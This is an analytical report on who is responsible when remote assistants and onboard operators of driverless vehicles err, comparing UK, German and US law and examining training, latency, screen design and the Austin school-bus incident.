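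The act's long prison terms for company staff are for offences involving information. A company that gives the minister false or misleading information relevant to safety, or withholds information it must provide, commits an offence with a maximum sentence of five years in prison. The maximum rises to 14 years if accurate and complete information would have revealed a heightened risk of a dangerous incident and such an incident then kills or seriously injures someone. Regulations can require the company to nominate a person responsible for its information. If the company commits the basic offence, so does that person, unless they prove that they took all reasonable precautions. Senior managers who consented to the offence or connived in it are also guilty. A manager who told the minister that assistants answer within five seconds, knowing that they take thirty, could therefore face far more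 serious legal consequences than an assistant who answered wrongly.

Investigators' powers extend to control centres abroad. They can require a company to make available for interview anyone who has done paid work for it in any capacity, even someone with no other connection with the United Kingdom, and the interview can take place online. In most criminal cases, prosecutors cannot use the answers against the person who gave them, which gives an assistant some reason to be candid.

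Passengers face little legal risk from riding in a driverless vehicle. Using one without an authorised system and a licensed operator will be an offence, punishable by up to life in prison if the vehicle kills someone. However, a person who could not reasonably have known that the licence was missing will have a defence. Passengers are still responsible for what they do to the equipment. Since January 2026, the existing offence of tampering with a vehicle's mechanism has also covered on-board equipment for controlling the vehicle automatically or from outside, including the equipment's software.

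### Germany: a supervisor with personal duties

Germany has had its rules in force for several years. They are in sections 1d to 1l of the Road Traffic Act, Bundesministerium der Justiz's *Straßenverkehrsgesetz* (1909), which the legislature last amended in May 2026. The manufacturer must declare that the vehicle meets the technical requirements, protect it and its radio link against attack, and offer training to the people who run it. The vehicle's keeper, normally the operating company, must maintain it and ensure that someone carries out the technical supervision. The technical supervisor must be a natural person, who can deactivate the vehicle and release manoeuvres for it. This person has four duties:

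- Assess a manoeuvre when the vehicle asks, and release it if the data allow a judgement and the manoeuvre does not endanger traffic.
- Deactivate the autonomous function immediately when the vehicle signals that this is necessary.
- Assess the vehicle's reports about its own condition and start any measures needed for road safety.
- Contact the occupants immediately when the vehicle enters a minimal risk condition, and start the measures needed for road safety.

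The technical requirements oblige the vehicle to give the supervisor the means to carry out these duties. When the vehicle could continue only by breaking a traffic rule, it must stop, propose manoeuvres and send the data needed to judge them, leaving the supervisor enough time to decide. If the data are too poor to judge a manoeuvre, the supervisor has no duty to approve it, and the vehicle stays where it is. The vehicle must also check any manoeuvre the supervisor specifies and stop safely if it would endanger people.

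Under German law, a supervisor can deactivate the vehicle at any time but is required to do so only when the vehicle sends a signal, and the act does not require permanent monitoring in normal service. An ADS that fails to recognise roadworks, as happened on Highway 101, would send no signal. The occupants must also be able to deactivate the vehicle, so passengers could intervene in that situation, but the law does not make them responsible for doing so.

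The duty to contact occupants is the firmest rule on passenger communication in the laws covered here. It applies at every minimal risk condition, including a quiet stop at the kerb, whether or not a passenger presses a help button. German law also defines this condition more broadly than Wolf and colleagues do, requiring the stop to give the greatest possible safety to occupants as well as to other people. The statute sets no time limit in seconds but requires contact *unverzüglich* ("immediately"), which in German law means without culpable delay. A supervisor with two stopped vehicles could therefore reasonably call the one with smoke in the cabin first.

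The duty to contact passengers falls on the supervisor, which is awkward for a company that separates remote assistance from rider support. If a rider-support agent makes the call while the supervisor works on the vehicle, the company can argue that the supervisor arranged the contact, but the text does not clearly allow that arrangement. A cautious company would give supervisors their own voice line to the cabin and add the agent to the same call. It would also limit how many vehicles each supervisor covers, because one power failure could stop dozens at once and require contact with the people in all of them.

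### California and other American states

California acts mainly against the company. Under rules that its Department of Motor Vehicles adopted in April 2026, police can cite the company for a moving violation when there is no driver in the vehicle, according to ABC7 News' *Driverless cars can now get citations*. The department can also limit a company's fleet size, locations, speeds or operation in bad weather without ending the service, as California DMV explains. The emergency-response duties took effect on 1 July, according to Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026).

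The rules include new standards for remote-operations staff, according to Used Car News' *State DMV Adopts Autonomous Vehicle Regs*. California DMV's *Final Statement of Reasons* (2026) shows that the department modified its proposal twice after the first consultation, so companies should rely only on the final text for these standards. One draft, California DMV's *Modified Regulatory Text* (2026), appears to drop continuous supervision by a test driver or remote operator from the definition of a test vehicle. Remote operators are easier to blame for missing a hazard if the rules define them as supervisors than if their job is to answer requests.

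Two California agencies regulate driverless passenger service. Even before the 2026 revision, the Department of Motor Vehicles' rules required driverless vehicles to have a link through which passengers and a remote operator could talk if a failure endangered people or kept the vehicle from working properly. The California Public Utilities Commission licenses the passenger service and reviews each company's passenger safety plan. A company that changes who answers the help button should therefore check both its vehicle permit and its safety plan. Neither agency's rules determine who compensates a passenger after a wrong answer, so courts must decide.

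Other states have named an operator by statute, with opposite results. Gallun told Yoshida that in Alabama, a person who remotely operates a commercial vehicle counts as its operator in traffic and criminal law. Someone in the Philippines with no Alabama driving licence could therefore be charged with traffic offences or even crimes, while the company can remain liable as the employer. In Texas, she said, the ADS is the operator, so a victim has to argue that the product was defective or that the company deployed it carelessly. Gallun says companies prefer this to a negligence claim. It is usually worse for the victim because, as Koopman points out in the same article, proving a defect means reverse-engineering the software at great expense.

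Neither approach clearly covers remote assistance. An assistant who tells a lorry in Alabama that a light is green has not steered it, and may not have "operated" it. In Texas, a court would have to decide whether the assistant's mistake was a defect in the product, a careless act by an employee, or both. The criterion that Shi and colleagues propose, the stage at which the vehicle processes the human's input, could help a court classify what the assistant did, but not decide who should pay.

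No federal bill on remote operators appears to have become law, and an inquiry by Senator Edward J. Markey's office could not impose duties on the companies that answered it. A company working in several states must determine in each one whether its remote assistants count as operators, and passengers' rights can differ from state to state.

### The UN regulation

*New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reported in June 2026 that a UN forum had approved the first global rules for fully autonomous driving. On 30 July, the United Nations (2026) sent the rules, as draft Regulation 185, to the member countries of its 1958 vehicle agreement. The regulation will be adopted unless more than one-fifth of them object within six months, so it cannot take effect before the end of January 2027. It matters for Britain and Germany but not directly for California, because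 the United States does not belong to the agreement.

The regulation covers cars, buses, lorries and light four-wheeled vehicles (GlobalAutoRegs, 2026). Its main requirements apply to the manufacturer, who must use a safety case (a structured argument backed by evidence) and a safety management system to show that the ADS poses no unreasonable risk (Connected Automated Driving, *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). The first version does not address remote assistance, which is on a list of subjects the UN working group may take up later (GlobalAutoRegs, *ADS IWG*). For now, a manufacturer could win approval for a vehicle under this regulation while national law alone governs the people who advise the vehicle remotely.

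### Blaming the nearest person

Where the law is unclear, people tend to blame whoever was closest to the accident. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish described this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), named after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. In a moral crumple zone, Elish argues, a human operator with limited control takes the blame for a failure, which protects the reputation of the technical system. Her examples include the nuclear accident at Three Mile Island and the loss of Air France Flight 447, where public accounts focused more on operators' errors than on the systems that had confused them. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018, prosecutors charged the employee behind the wheel but not the company.

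Remote assistants could easily become the next example. A log can link one employee to a wrong answer, but the decisions that made that answer likely, such as how far to compress the video or whether to offer a "cannot tell" button, are spread over years of meetings. Koopman (2026), in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers*, warns against blaming every crash on "semi-disposable remote assistants", especially if they live outside the jurisdiction. He does not excuse them altogether, since their answers can make a vehicle less safe.

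There is a serious case for keeping individual duties. People may take less care if someone else always bears the consequences, and an assistant who guesses a traffic light's colour to clear a queue has done wrong even if the company caused the queue. Personal duties can also protect employees. A German supervisor whose manager wants faster answers can reply that the statute requires a release only when the data allow a judgement. An assistant without personal duties can't give that answer and has to rely on the manager's good sense.

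The opposite risk is that fear of punishment makes people hide mistakes, or answer "cannot tell" so often that vehicles block the road. Public evidence from robotaxi control centres is too thin to show which effect is stronger. The sensible position is to keep individual duties but limit them to what the individual could actually do. Three questions set that limit:

- **Information:** did the person have the facts that showed the choice was wrong, or would they have had them by doing the job properly?
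- **Time:** did they have long enough to understand those facts and act on them?
- **Power:** could they have made the vehicle do something else, or reached someone who could?

Blaming the person is fair only if all three answers are yes. The agent on the phone to the circling Waymo in Scottsdale knew what was wrong and had several minutes to act. If she could neither stop the car nor reach a colleague who could, the answer to the third question is no and she deserves no blame. The wording of the first question matters because an assistant should not escape blame by looking at a phone instead of the screen.

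Time is the easiest of the three to overestimate. Koopman thinks the often-quoted ten seconds may be enough for a prepared driver to take over on an empty highway, but that someone who joins in the middle of an emergency may need 45 seconds or a minute. A remote operator also can't hear the sounds or feel the motion that a driver would. A company that gives its staff ten seconds for every situation is therefore responsible for some of their mistakes.

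If an answer is "no", the same three questions apply to whoever chose the camera, the time limit and the operator's powers. That person usually had months to think, access to test results and the authority to spend money. This largely answers the worry about care, since the duty moves to someone able to carry it out. The British offences for nominated individuals work in a similar way, though they cover only what the company tells the authorities, not how it designs the job.

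### One wrong answer under three laws

Suppose a driverless robotaxi waits at a temporary traffic light whose colour it cannot detect in low sun. It prompts a remote assistant, who works for a contractor abroad, to say whether the light is green. The assistant says yes, but the light is red. The robotaxi enters the junction and brakes hard for a van, and a passenger breaks a wrist. The robotaxi then pulls over and switches on its hazard lights.

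In one version of the case, the picture clearly shows a red light, and the assistant has 20 seconds and a "cannot tell" button but answers carelessly. The assistant then meets all three parts of the test for blame. In another version, the software has highlighted the wrong lamp, the green one for the next lane, and the screen gives no sign of the error. The assistant then does not meet the part of the test that concerns information.

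In Britain, this trip could not yet take place under the new scheme. Once it can, an injured passenger should not need to know which version is true to be compensated. The Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018 makes the insurer pay people injured in an accident that an insured automated vehicle causes while driving itself. The insurer can then recover the money from whoever was at fault. Running the red light is a traffic infraction in both versions, so the minister can act against the self-driving entity. Whether the minister can also act against the operator depends on licensing regulations that do not exist yet. To charge the assistant with a driving offence, a prosecutor would first have to persuade a court that answering the question counted as driving.

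In Germany, the vehicle would more likely request permission for a manoeuvre than ask about a colour, because the statute describes the supervisor's work in terms of manoeuvres. Under section 7 of the Road Traffic Act, the keeper compensates the passenger without proof of fault. In the first version, the supervisor breached a duty by releasing a manoeuvre that endangered traffic, and could be charged under general criminal law with negligently causing bodily harm. In the second, the supervisor has a good defence, and attention shifts to the manufacturer and the data. A supervisor who saw only glare and guessed would be in a worse position than the one the software misled, because the duty to release a manoeuvre applies only when the data allow a judgement. In every version, the supervisor must contact the passenger as soon as the car has come to its safe stop.

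It is less clear that the vehicle should have refused, because the German requirement to check and reject a dangerous manoeuvre refers to manoeuvres the supervisor specifies. Here the vehicle proposed the manoeuvre and the supervisor only released it. The general requirement to avoid accidents still applies, but the vehicle did brake for the van, so a lawyer for the manufacturer could argue that it worked as lawmakers intended.

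In California, police can cite the company for the red light and the Department of Motor Vehicles can restrict its service. To be compensated, the passenger would have to settle or sue. In the first version, the obvious claim is that the assistant was negligent and the employer is liable, although the operating company may reply that the contractor was the employer. In the second, the passenger probably needs to prove a defect in the software. The passenger does not know which version is true when the claim begins, and may have to plead both and fight to obtain the recording. Criminal or traffic liability for the assistant looks unlikely, because California's Vehicle Code has long defined the operator of a driverless vehicle as the person who causes the technology to engage, and the assistant only answered a question after the trip had begun.

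The law is weakest when the vehicle makes a mistake without asking for human help. Suppose the robotaxi wrongly identifies the light as green while an incident responder who could stop it is looking at another screen. A British operator will have general responsibility for detecting problems, but the act does not specify how closely anyone must monitor the vehicle, and close monitoring could take it outside the definition of autonomous travel. A German supervisor has no statutory duty to deactivate the vehicle without a signal from it. In California, a passenger could argue that a careful company would have had someone watching, and a jury would have to decide without an established standard for how many vehicles one person can watch.

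An assistant could face discipline or dismissal long before any of these cases ends. None of these vehicle laws stops a contractor from dismissing the assistant in the second version the next morning to show its client that it has acted. The operating company can prevent this by writing the three questions into its contracts with staff and suppliers, and by barring discipline until someone outside the assistant's line of management has answered them from the recording. It should also agree to pay for a lawyer if a foreign prosecutor or court calls the assistant, because a week of legal fees may exceed the assistant's annual pay.

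## Training remote assistants and answering a vehicle's request

Whether it is fair to blame a remote assistant for a wrong answer depends heavily on whom the operating company hired, how it trained them, and what it put on their screens. According to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, no U.S. federal standard governs any of this. The letters from Aurora and the other companies are the fullest public account of the standards they set for themselves.

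### Who may answer

Nearly all remote assistants have a driver's licence, though not always an American one. About half of Waymo's assistants are in the Philippines and need only a local licence. At the other six companies, every assistant has a US licence, except for a few at Motional whose physical disabilities prevent them from getting one.

| Company | Driving record | Training before unsupervised work | Working time |
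|---|---|---|---|
| Aurora (trucks) | At least five years' driving history, clean record | Coursework, shadowing, assisted practice, skill assessments | 12-hour day or night shifts, three or four days a week |
| May Mobility | Driving-history check | Bootcamp, simulation, certification, then supervised work with real vehicles | Just under 7 hours of active work a day, with a 10-minute break for every 75 minutes |
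| Motional | Background check | About 60 days of classroom, closed-course and supervised work | Not stated |
| Nuro | Clean record | A "structured" qualification programme | Not stated |
| Tesla | Licence held for at least three years, clean record | Classroom and behind-the-wheel training, simulated cases, sign-off by a team lead | About 7.5 hours of active work a day, at most five days in a row |

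Aurora requires applicants to have a driving licence so that it can check their driving records. The senator's office argues that a foreign licence is no substitute for an American one because the rules of the road differ. But the rules also differ between American states, and a licence from Michigan, where Waymo has a control centre, doesn't prove that its holder knows the law in Texas. Waymo told the senator that it trains its assistants in the Philippines on local road rules. A better safeguard than requiring a licence is to test all assistants, in Michigan as well as the Philippines, on the rules of each city they serve, and to retest them when those rules change.

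Motional's exception is sensible for a similar reason, since someone who cannot press a pedal may still be excellent at judging whether a lane is clear. Waymo also tests its assistants for colour blindness and spatial recognition, which are more relevant to the job than the ability to parallel park.

May Mobility describes the most gradual training. Recruits attend a bootcamp of several days and practise on interactive simulations. Assessors then score them on company policy and on how they handle simulated cases. Those who pass assist real vehicles under close supervision, first on closed roads and then on public ones. Waymo certifies its assistants for particular kinds of request, and its software sends each request only to someone certified for it. This is a good arrangement because someone who reliably spots litter in a cabin may be poor at reading a traffic signal.

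None of the five companies in the table gives its pass mark or the number of scenes in its test. A test with few scenes cannot establish a low error rate. To be 95% confident that an assistant gets no more than 1% of answers wrong, a company needs a perfect score on about 300 scenes, because someone who errs exactly 1% of the time has about a 5% chance of answering them all correctly (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05). A perfect score on 50 scenes is still compatible with an error rate of nearly 6%. Few companies will test a recruit on 300 scenes of one kind, such as stopped school buses, in one sitting, but they can reach that number over months by inserting recorded scenes with known answers into an assistant's quiet periods.

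Working hours differ more between the companies than hiring rules do. An Aurora specialist can be on duty for 12 hours, day or night, while May Mobility's agents take a ten-minute break after every 75 minutes. None of the five companies has published error rates by hour of shift, so there is no public evidence that assistants give worse answers on longer shifts. A company that logs its assistants' mistakes can easily check whether they become more frequent towards the end of a shift.

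The companies also treat mistakes differently. Tesla's team leads audit randomly selected cases and take anyone with a gap in their knowledge off live work for coaching. May Mobility turns a badly handled session into a training simulation, counsels the agent, and dismisses agents whose mistakes are serious or persistent. Aurora investigates how the error happened and may change its software or procedures. All three approaches may be useful, but only Aurora describes looking for a cause outside the person. If the question on the screen was confusing, coaching the assistant who misread it will probably not stop the next one from misreading it too.

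The Automated Vehicle Safety Consortium, the industry group whose guidance separates assistance from driving, made some suggestions on training in SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Use Case* (2023). Aurora says its operation conforms to that document. On 25 August 2026 the consortium published a separate document on the subject, SAE International's *AVSC Best Practice for ADS Remote Assistance Training and Human Factors*, which covers training, qualification, assessment and the human factors that affect performance. The companies' letters don't show whether they follow the new guidance, because the last letter was written five months before it. A transit agency hiring a robotaxi company could ask for evidence on each of the four subjects in the new document. The senator's office has announced a bill that would set standards for assistants' qualifications and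 location, and for latency.

### From trigger to close

Wolf and Diermeyer (2025), in *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles*, asked nine experts, each with at least a year's experience of remote operation, to describe what the vehicle and the operator do in a session. They merged the answers into a sequence of twelve steps, some of which apply only when the operator can choose between assisting and driving. For assistance alone, the sequence has seven steps. Suppose a robotaxi comes up behind a stationary lorry with its hazard lights on, and the ADS cannot determine whether the lorry is parked or queuing.

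1. **Trigger.** The ADS recognises that it has a problem and stops behind the lorry. Most of the experts assigned to remote assistance had the vehicle carry out a minimal risk manoeuvre at this point, while it sends its notification.
2. **Question.** Software turns the problem into a request, such as "Is this lorry parked?", and assigns it to a free assistant. Tesla's staff cannot pick a vehicle to connect to, because the software makes every assignment.
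3. **View.** The assistant connects and sees live video, a map, and the path the ADS intends to take.
4. **Answer.** The assistant chooses "parked", "in a queue" or "cannot tell". For another type of request, the assistant might draw a path.
5. **Check.** The ADS compares the answer with what its sensors detect now, so far as it can. May Mobility's software also blocks commands that have expired.
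6. **Execution.** The robotaxi pulls out around the lorry, with the ADS steering.
7. **Close.** The ADS resumes its planned route, and the assistant disconnects and becomes available for the next request.

The experts left two of the transitions vague, and Wolf and Diermeyer could not establish from their answers whether the operator or the vehicle should start the session, or which of them should declare it over. This uncertainty matters most at the end of the session. In the experts' sequence, the operator keeps watching after the vehicle resumes driving itself, and can intervene if something goes wrong. Waymo's assistants typically spend only seconds on a request before they return to the pool. That frees them for other vehicles, but it may also mean that the assistant who answered never sees what the car did next. For any answer that sends a car past a signal, the company should keep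 the assistant connected until the car is through, and give that assistant a stop command.

A session can also fail because nobody answers or because the connection drops. Aurora requires that a truck stay safe if no specialist responds, for instance by pulling off the freeway. This works as long as the ADS can still drive where it is. *Teleoperation Operational Design Domain based on Minimal Risk Maneuver Capability* (Brettin, Salem and colleagues, 2026) describes a case where it can't. An automated vehicle reaches roadworks outside its operational design domain, and a remote operator guides it through. If the connection degrades halfway, the operator can no longer control the vehicle properly, and the ADS is somewhere it wasn't designed to drive. The vehicle might hit a worker, or brake so hard that the car behind runs into it. In earlier simulations, several of the same researchers found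 that braking in a straight line on an urban road could be unsafe for this reason.

Engineers have not settled how far a vehicle's safety may depend on its radio link. Brettin and colleagues cite BSI Flex 1886, a document from Britain's national standards body, as one of several signs of this. They argue that safety should not rely on the link, and that a vehicle should accept remote help only where it can bring itself to an acceptable stop without that help, using a dedicated system if the ADS cannot do it. Companies can accordingly teach assistants never to send a vehicle anywhere it could not stop safely if the link failed.

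### Studies of the assistant's screen

A remote assistant who answers a vehicle's request has not seen the events that led up to it. One remote operator interviewed for *Guiding, not Driving* (Tener and Lanir, 2025) described this as landing "from nowhere". She valued a display of the traffic signs the vehicle had already passed, because it showed her some of what she had missed.

Wolf and Diermeyer had their nine experts rate 57 possible items of information from 0 (irrelevant) to 2 (necessary). For remote assistance, all nine gave the top score to four items: the camera video, the vehicle's speed, who is in control, and the mode of control. Engine speed and oil temperature scored close to 0. The researchers then built a click-through mock-up of the screen and tested it online with 36 people, mostly men in their twenties. Participants guided a car along about 50 metres of an American residential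 street by clicking on the road ahead. They first used a display that always showed everything, then one that showed fewer items while the car was driving itself.

The second display looked better on most measures. Average completion time fell from 76.7 to 64.8 seconds, and the usability score rose from 68.5 to 76.6 out of 100. But everyone used the displays in the same order and on the same street, so some or all of the gain may come from practice, as Wolf and Diermeyer acknowledge. Twelve of the 36 participants noticed no difference between the two, and clicks in the wrong place rose from 10 to 14. Experts rated the latency display and the camera inside the cabin as more important (1.5 and 1.25) than participants did (1.0 and 0.56), probably because the test used a sequence of still photographs, which has no latency and no passengers. A company that tests its screens only on volunteers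 clicking through pictures could remove features its assistants need when a passenger is in trouble.

Tener and Lanir, at the University of Haifa, built a tablet prototype in which the operator picks commands such as "bypass from left" instead of drawing a path. It had 175 screens and covered three situations: police blocking the road, a static obstacle, and a merge into heavy traffic. Fourteen people with professional experience of remote vehicles worked through it, and all but one thought that guiding a vehicle by such commands was realistic and desirable. They rated its overall usability 2.78 on a scale from 1 (best) to 7, about the same as the benchmark of 2.82 from other products. They rated the quality of its information 3.46, worse than the benchmark of 3.02.

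The participants' complaints are more useful than the scores. Several could not tell whether "progress slowly" meant the car would creep forward a fixed distance or keep going until told to stop. Others found the video so absorbing that they might miss a warning at the edge of the screen, so a message such as "picture delayed" should appear over the video. Three worried that a view resembling a driving game would make people careless. Four said they would rather have a steering wheel and pedals for the merge into heavy traffic, which suggests that the command approach works better for a blocked lane than for merging into moving traffic.

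*Revisiting Direct Control* (2026) had 18 participants remotely drive a real, full-size vehicle around a circuit using several displays, in varied order to offset practice effects, and measured how far each driver strayed from a reference path. This tests steering well, but an assistant's main risk is misjudging a scene. Neither Wolf and Diermeyer nor Tener and Lanir measured how often that happens. An operating company has to measure this itself, by showing assistants recorded scenes on the real screen at the real video quality and counting the wrong answers.

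### Milliseconds and seconds

Waymo reports a median one-way latency of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those abroad. Half of all transmissions take longer than the median, and the figures don't show how much longer. At Motional, information takes 300 milliseconds to travel from the vehicle to the assistant but only 80 to travel back, presumably because video is much bulkier than a command. Nuro reported a latency of 200 milliseconds to the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey. May Mobility's latency is usually between 100 and 140 milliseconds but can reach 500, and Zoox's worst case is 333. Aurora gave the office no latency figures.

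The senator's office sees a serious risk in these differences, though it concedes that no research has established what latency makes remote assistance dangerous. A car at 35 miles per hour travels about 4 metres in 250 milliseconds and 8 metres in 500. If the assistant then takes five seconds to look at the picture and answer, the car travels another 78 metres. At that speed, moving Waymo's overseas work to the United States would shorten the distance the car covers by about a metre and a half for each direction the signal travels, while answering one second sooner would shorten it by nearly 16 metres.

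Most vehicles are stationary or nearly so while they wait for an answer, so the movement of other road users usually matters most. A child walking at an ordinary pace moves about 35 centimetres in 250 milliseconds and 7 metres in five seconds, enough to cross two lanes. An answer that was right when the assistant looked at the screen can therefore be wrong by the time the car acts on it, even over a perfect connection.

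Pressing assistants to answer faster is a poor remedy, and it is better to make their answers expire. The company could attach to each answer the time of the last video frame the assistant saw, and have the ADS discard the answer after a set interval or as soon as something relevant in the scene changes. "The crossing is clear" might be valid for one second, and "the lorry is parked" for a minute. Motional judges its agents partly by how long they take to connect and resolve a request. Any company that does this should weigh accuracy at least as heavily, or its staff will learn to guess.

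Latency still matters in some cases. A varying delay makes the video stutter, so the assistant may miss a brief event such as the flash of a signal. A long delay also makes a remote stop command less effective, because the vehicle continues doing the wrong thing until the command arrives. The screen should therefore show the current delay, and the software should disable the riskier types of answer when the delay exceeds a limit.

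### A "No" in Austin

The best-documented case of a remote assistant giving a vehicle a wrong answer comes from Austin, Texas. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents but does not regulate companies, published a preliminary account, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026).

At about 7:55 on the morning of 12 January 2026, a westbound school bus stopped in the right lane of East Oltorf Street to pick up students, with its red lights flashing and both stop arms out. The street has two through-lanes in each direction and no divider, and Texas law required oncoming drivers to stop. It was daylight, and the weather was clear and the road dry. An oncoming Waymo with nobody inside was the first vehicle to stop for the bus. Three cars then passed the bus in the westbound lane beside it.

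The Waymo sent remote assistance the prompt "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car passed the bus, this one in the eastbound lane next to the Waymo. An assistant in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo then passed the bus while its stop arms were still extended, and the car behind the Waymo followed. Six vehicles, including the Waymo, passed the bus illegally during that stop, and none of them hit anyone.

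The senator's office asked whether the assistant had a US driver's licence and whether high latency had given them an outdated picture. Neither is a likely explanation. Waymo requires all its assistants to hold a licence, and this one worked in Michigan. The car was standing still, and the stop arms were still out when it drove past, so a picture a few hundred milliseconds old would have shown much the same scene. The assistant also didn't need to know any Texas law, because the prompt was only about what was visible.

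The NTSB has not yet explained why the assistant answered "No". The assistant may have been careless, the video may have been poor, or the assistant may have taken the traffic flowing past the bus as a sign that its signals were off. The wording could also have contributed, since "No" can mean either that the vehicle is not a school bus or that it is one with its signals off. Five human drivers in Austin made the same illegal pass with a direct view of the bus, so remote assistants are not the only people who make this mistake. This case differs in that the ADS had behaved correctly until a person gave it false information. There was also no passenger on board to object.

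### The recall and what came after

Waymo's trouble with school buses in general should not be blamed on its assistants. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2025, after reports that robotaxis were breaking the law near school buses. On 10 December Waymo notified the agency that it was recalling 3,067 vehicles to update their software. Waymo said it had finished installing the update by mid-November, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The car on East Oltorf Street passed the bus two months after that.

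NHTSA followed up on 9 November 2026 with a recall query on 2,895 vehicles, to review whether the recall's remedy was adequate. The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations* (2026) reports NHTSA's statement that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said the remedy was complete. Austin's school district has documented 19 violations, including one in which a car stopped briefly and drove on while a student was crossing the street. Schools in Atlanta recorded another six.

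NHTSA describes the defect as one that could lead a car to pass a bus "after initially slowing or stopping". The January incident fits that description, but so would one in which the software alone determined that the car could go. A bystander could not tell the two apart, and only Waymo's records can show how many of the 25 violations involved a request for help and how many of those requests got a wrong answer. The right remedy depends on the cause, because better training will not help if the ADS never requested help, and the car could still pass a bus it had correctly detected if it follows a person's mistaken answer. NHTSA says it will determine what caused the incidents that followed the remedy.

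Waymo replied that it had made "significant improvements" to how its cars behave around school buses and had received no citations since March 2026. This is encouraging because that period includes the start of a new school year, but it also includes the summer holidays, and a car can pass a bus illegally without getting a citation. The number of school buses its cars met in that period, and the number they passed illegally, would be much better evidence.

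### Asking, waiting and checking twice

The Austin prompt would have been safer as two questions, "Are any red lights flashing?" and "Is a stop arm out?", each with a "cannot tell" button. The screen should replay several seconds of video beside the live picture, because a flashing lamp is dark part of the time and an assistant who only glances at it may miss the flash. Wrongly reporting that the signals are off could kill a child, whereas the opposite mistake causes only a short wait. To release the car, the assistant should therefore have to state explicitly that the lights are off and the arms folded, instead of pressing the same "No" used for trivial questions. Trainers can use Austin to show that other drivers' behaviour does not prove whether the signals are on.

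An automated vehicle stopped for a school bus does not need to send a request in many cases, because the bus drives away once the children have boarded. A company could have the ADS wait by default and send a request only after, say, three minutes, when the bus may have broken down or its driver may have forgotten to switch the lights off. The ADS would also keep waiting if the remote assistant answered "cannot tell", the connection was lost or the control centre did not reply. Waiting is the wrong default wherever standing still is dangerous, so the company has to choose a default for each type of question and place.

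The other protection is a second opinion, which the earlier authority table requires for answers that the ADS cannot check. How much it helps depends on why assistants make mistakes. As an invented example, suppose a fleet sends 1,000 school-bus prompts in a year. The signals are on in 900 cases and off in 100, and each assistant gets 1% of answers wrong. With one assistant, the expected number of cars that pass a bus illegally is 900 × 0.01 = 9. If two assistants must agree before the car moves, and their mistakes are independent, the expected number falls to 900 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.09, or about one illegal pass in 11 years.

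Mistakes are rarely independent when both assistants look at the same picture. Suppose that in five of the nine cases the sun or a dirty lens hid the signals so completely that anyone would have said they were off, and the other four were lapses of attention. The second assistant would then catch nearly all the lapses but repeat the other five mistakes.

| Who must say the signals are off | Illegal passes | Share of releases that are illegal |
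|---|---|---|
| One assistant | 9 | 8.3% |
| Two assistants, independent mistakes | 0.09 | 0.1% |
| Two assistants, five misleading pictures | About 5 | 4.9% |

The last column shows that an assistant who is 99% accurate can still be wrong in a large share of the answers that release a car. When the signals are nearly always on, reports that they are off are rare, and mistakes make up a large part of them. In this example, one assistant would release 108 cars, 99 correctly and 9 illegally, so one release in twelve would be wrong. A company that tracks only overall accuracy would miss this, so it should also track how often the answers that set a car moving are false.

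The company has to make the second check differ from the first to get more out of it. The second assistant should not see the first one's answer, and should look through another camera or at an uncompressed still image. If the ADS detected a stop arm with any confidence before it sent the prompt, and an assistant answers that there isn't one, the scene should be checked again before the car moves. The extra check adds a few seconds of staff time per prompt, which is little for 1,000 prompts a year but would be a great deal if the company applied it to every blocked lane. If both cameras show only glare, the car should wait until the bus has gone.

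## Supervising from a seat inside the vehicle

An employee in the car could have answered the Austin question by looking through the windscreen. An onboard operator, a supervisor in Koopman's terms, feels the brakes come on and can act without a radio link or a request from the ADS. The operator is often the only employee passengers can see, so they ask the operator questions, complain and want help with pushchairs when the operator should be watching the road.

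### Watching the road and looking after passengers

Flower, Calvert and Parkhurst (2024), in *Experiences of the Safety Operator Role in the MultiCAV Project*, interviewed six English bus drivers who supervised an automated minibus near Didcot in 2023. The drivers monitored the automated driving system (ADS) while keeping all the normal duties of a bus driver, including helping disabled passengers. The interviews took place during each of the minibus's two services. The first was a 12-minute circuit of a business park with a 20 mph limit, and the second was a 40-minute round trip to the railway station at up to 40 mph.

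The operator has to watch both the road and the passengers. At 40 mph, the bus travels 36 metres during a two-second glance at a passenger. Ramps and luggage can wait until the bus stops, but a passenger who feels ill or stands up between stops needs attention while it is moving.

The passengers also changed how the drivers supervised. The drivers had learned where the minibus tended to brake harshly, such as beside the entrance to an old power station, and took control before those places when people were on board. When the bus was empty and traffic was light, they let it drive almost the whole route. Taking over early was considerate, but it left the company with the least evidence about how the ADS copes with passengers and heavy traffic, which it most needs to know before removing the driver.

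Talking with passengers can distract the operator, but Flower and colleagues think that such contact, along with frequent takeovers and breaks, may also have helped the drivers stay attentive. A reasonable rule would let the operator answer short questions without turning round and leave longer ones for the next stop or a colleague. At Didcot a colleague was usually available because the drivers worked in pairs and took turns at the wheel, and they valued having someone else to chat with passengers.

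None of the six drivers reported boredom or trouble concentrating, and the two services ran without a safety incident or near miss. But they enjoyed the work and wanted to join the next stage, and nobody measured their reaction times or where they looked.

### What each arrangement allows in the last seconds

Scotland's CAVForth buses ran between Ferrytoll in Fife and Edinburgh Park with two staff on board. Stagecoach, the operator, kept a trained safety driver in the driver's seat, ready to take control "instantly". Arup, an engineering consultancy, describes the same driver as "not expected to touch the controls" while the bus drove itself. The driver's job was hard because it meant staying ready to intervene while normally having no need to. The second employee handled the passenger work and was free to walk through the bus and talk to people.

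Two employees were on board at all times, according to The Courier, while an ordinary bus needs one. Sustainable Bus reported in *Scottish CAVForth autonomous bus project will not be renewed* that the service ended because too few people used it. Stagecoach then withdrew from all its automated vehicle projects, according to Stonham's *Blow for autonomous bus plans as Stagecoach pulls out of trials* (2025).

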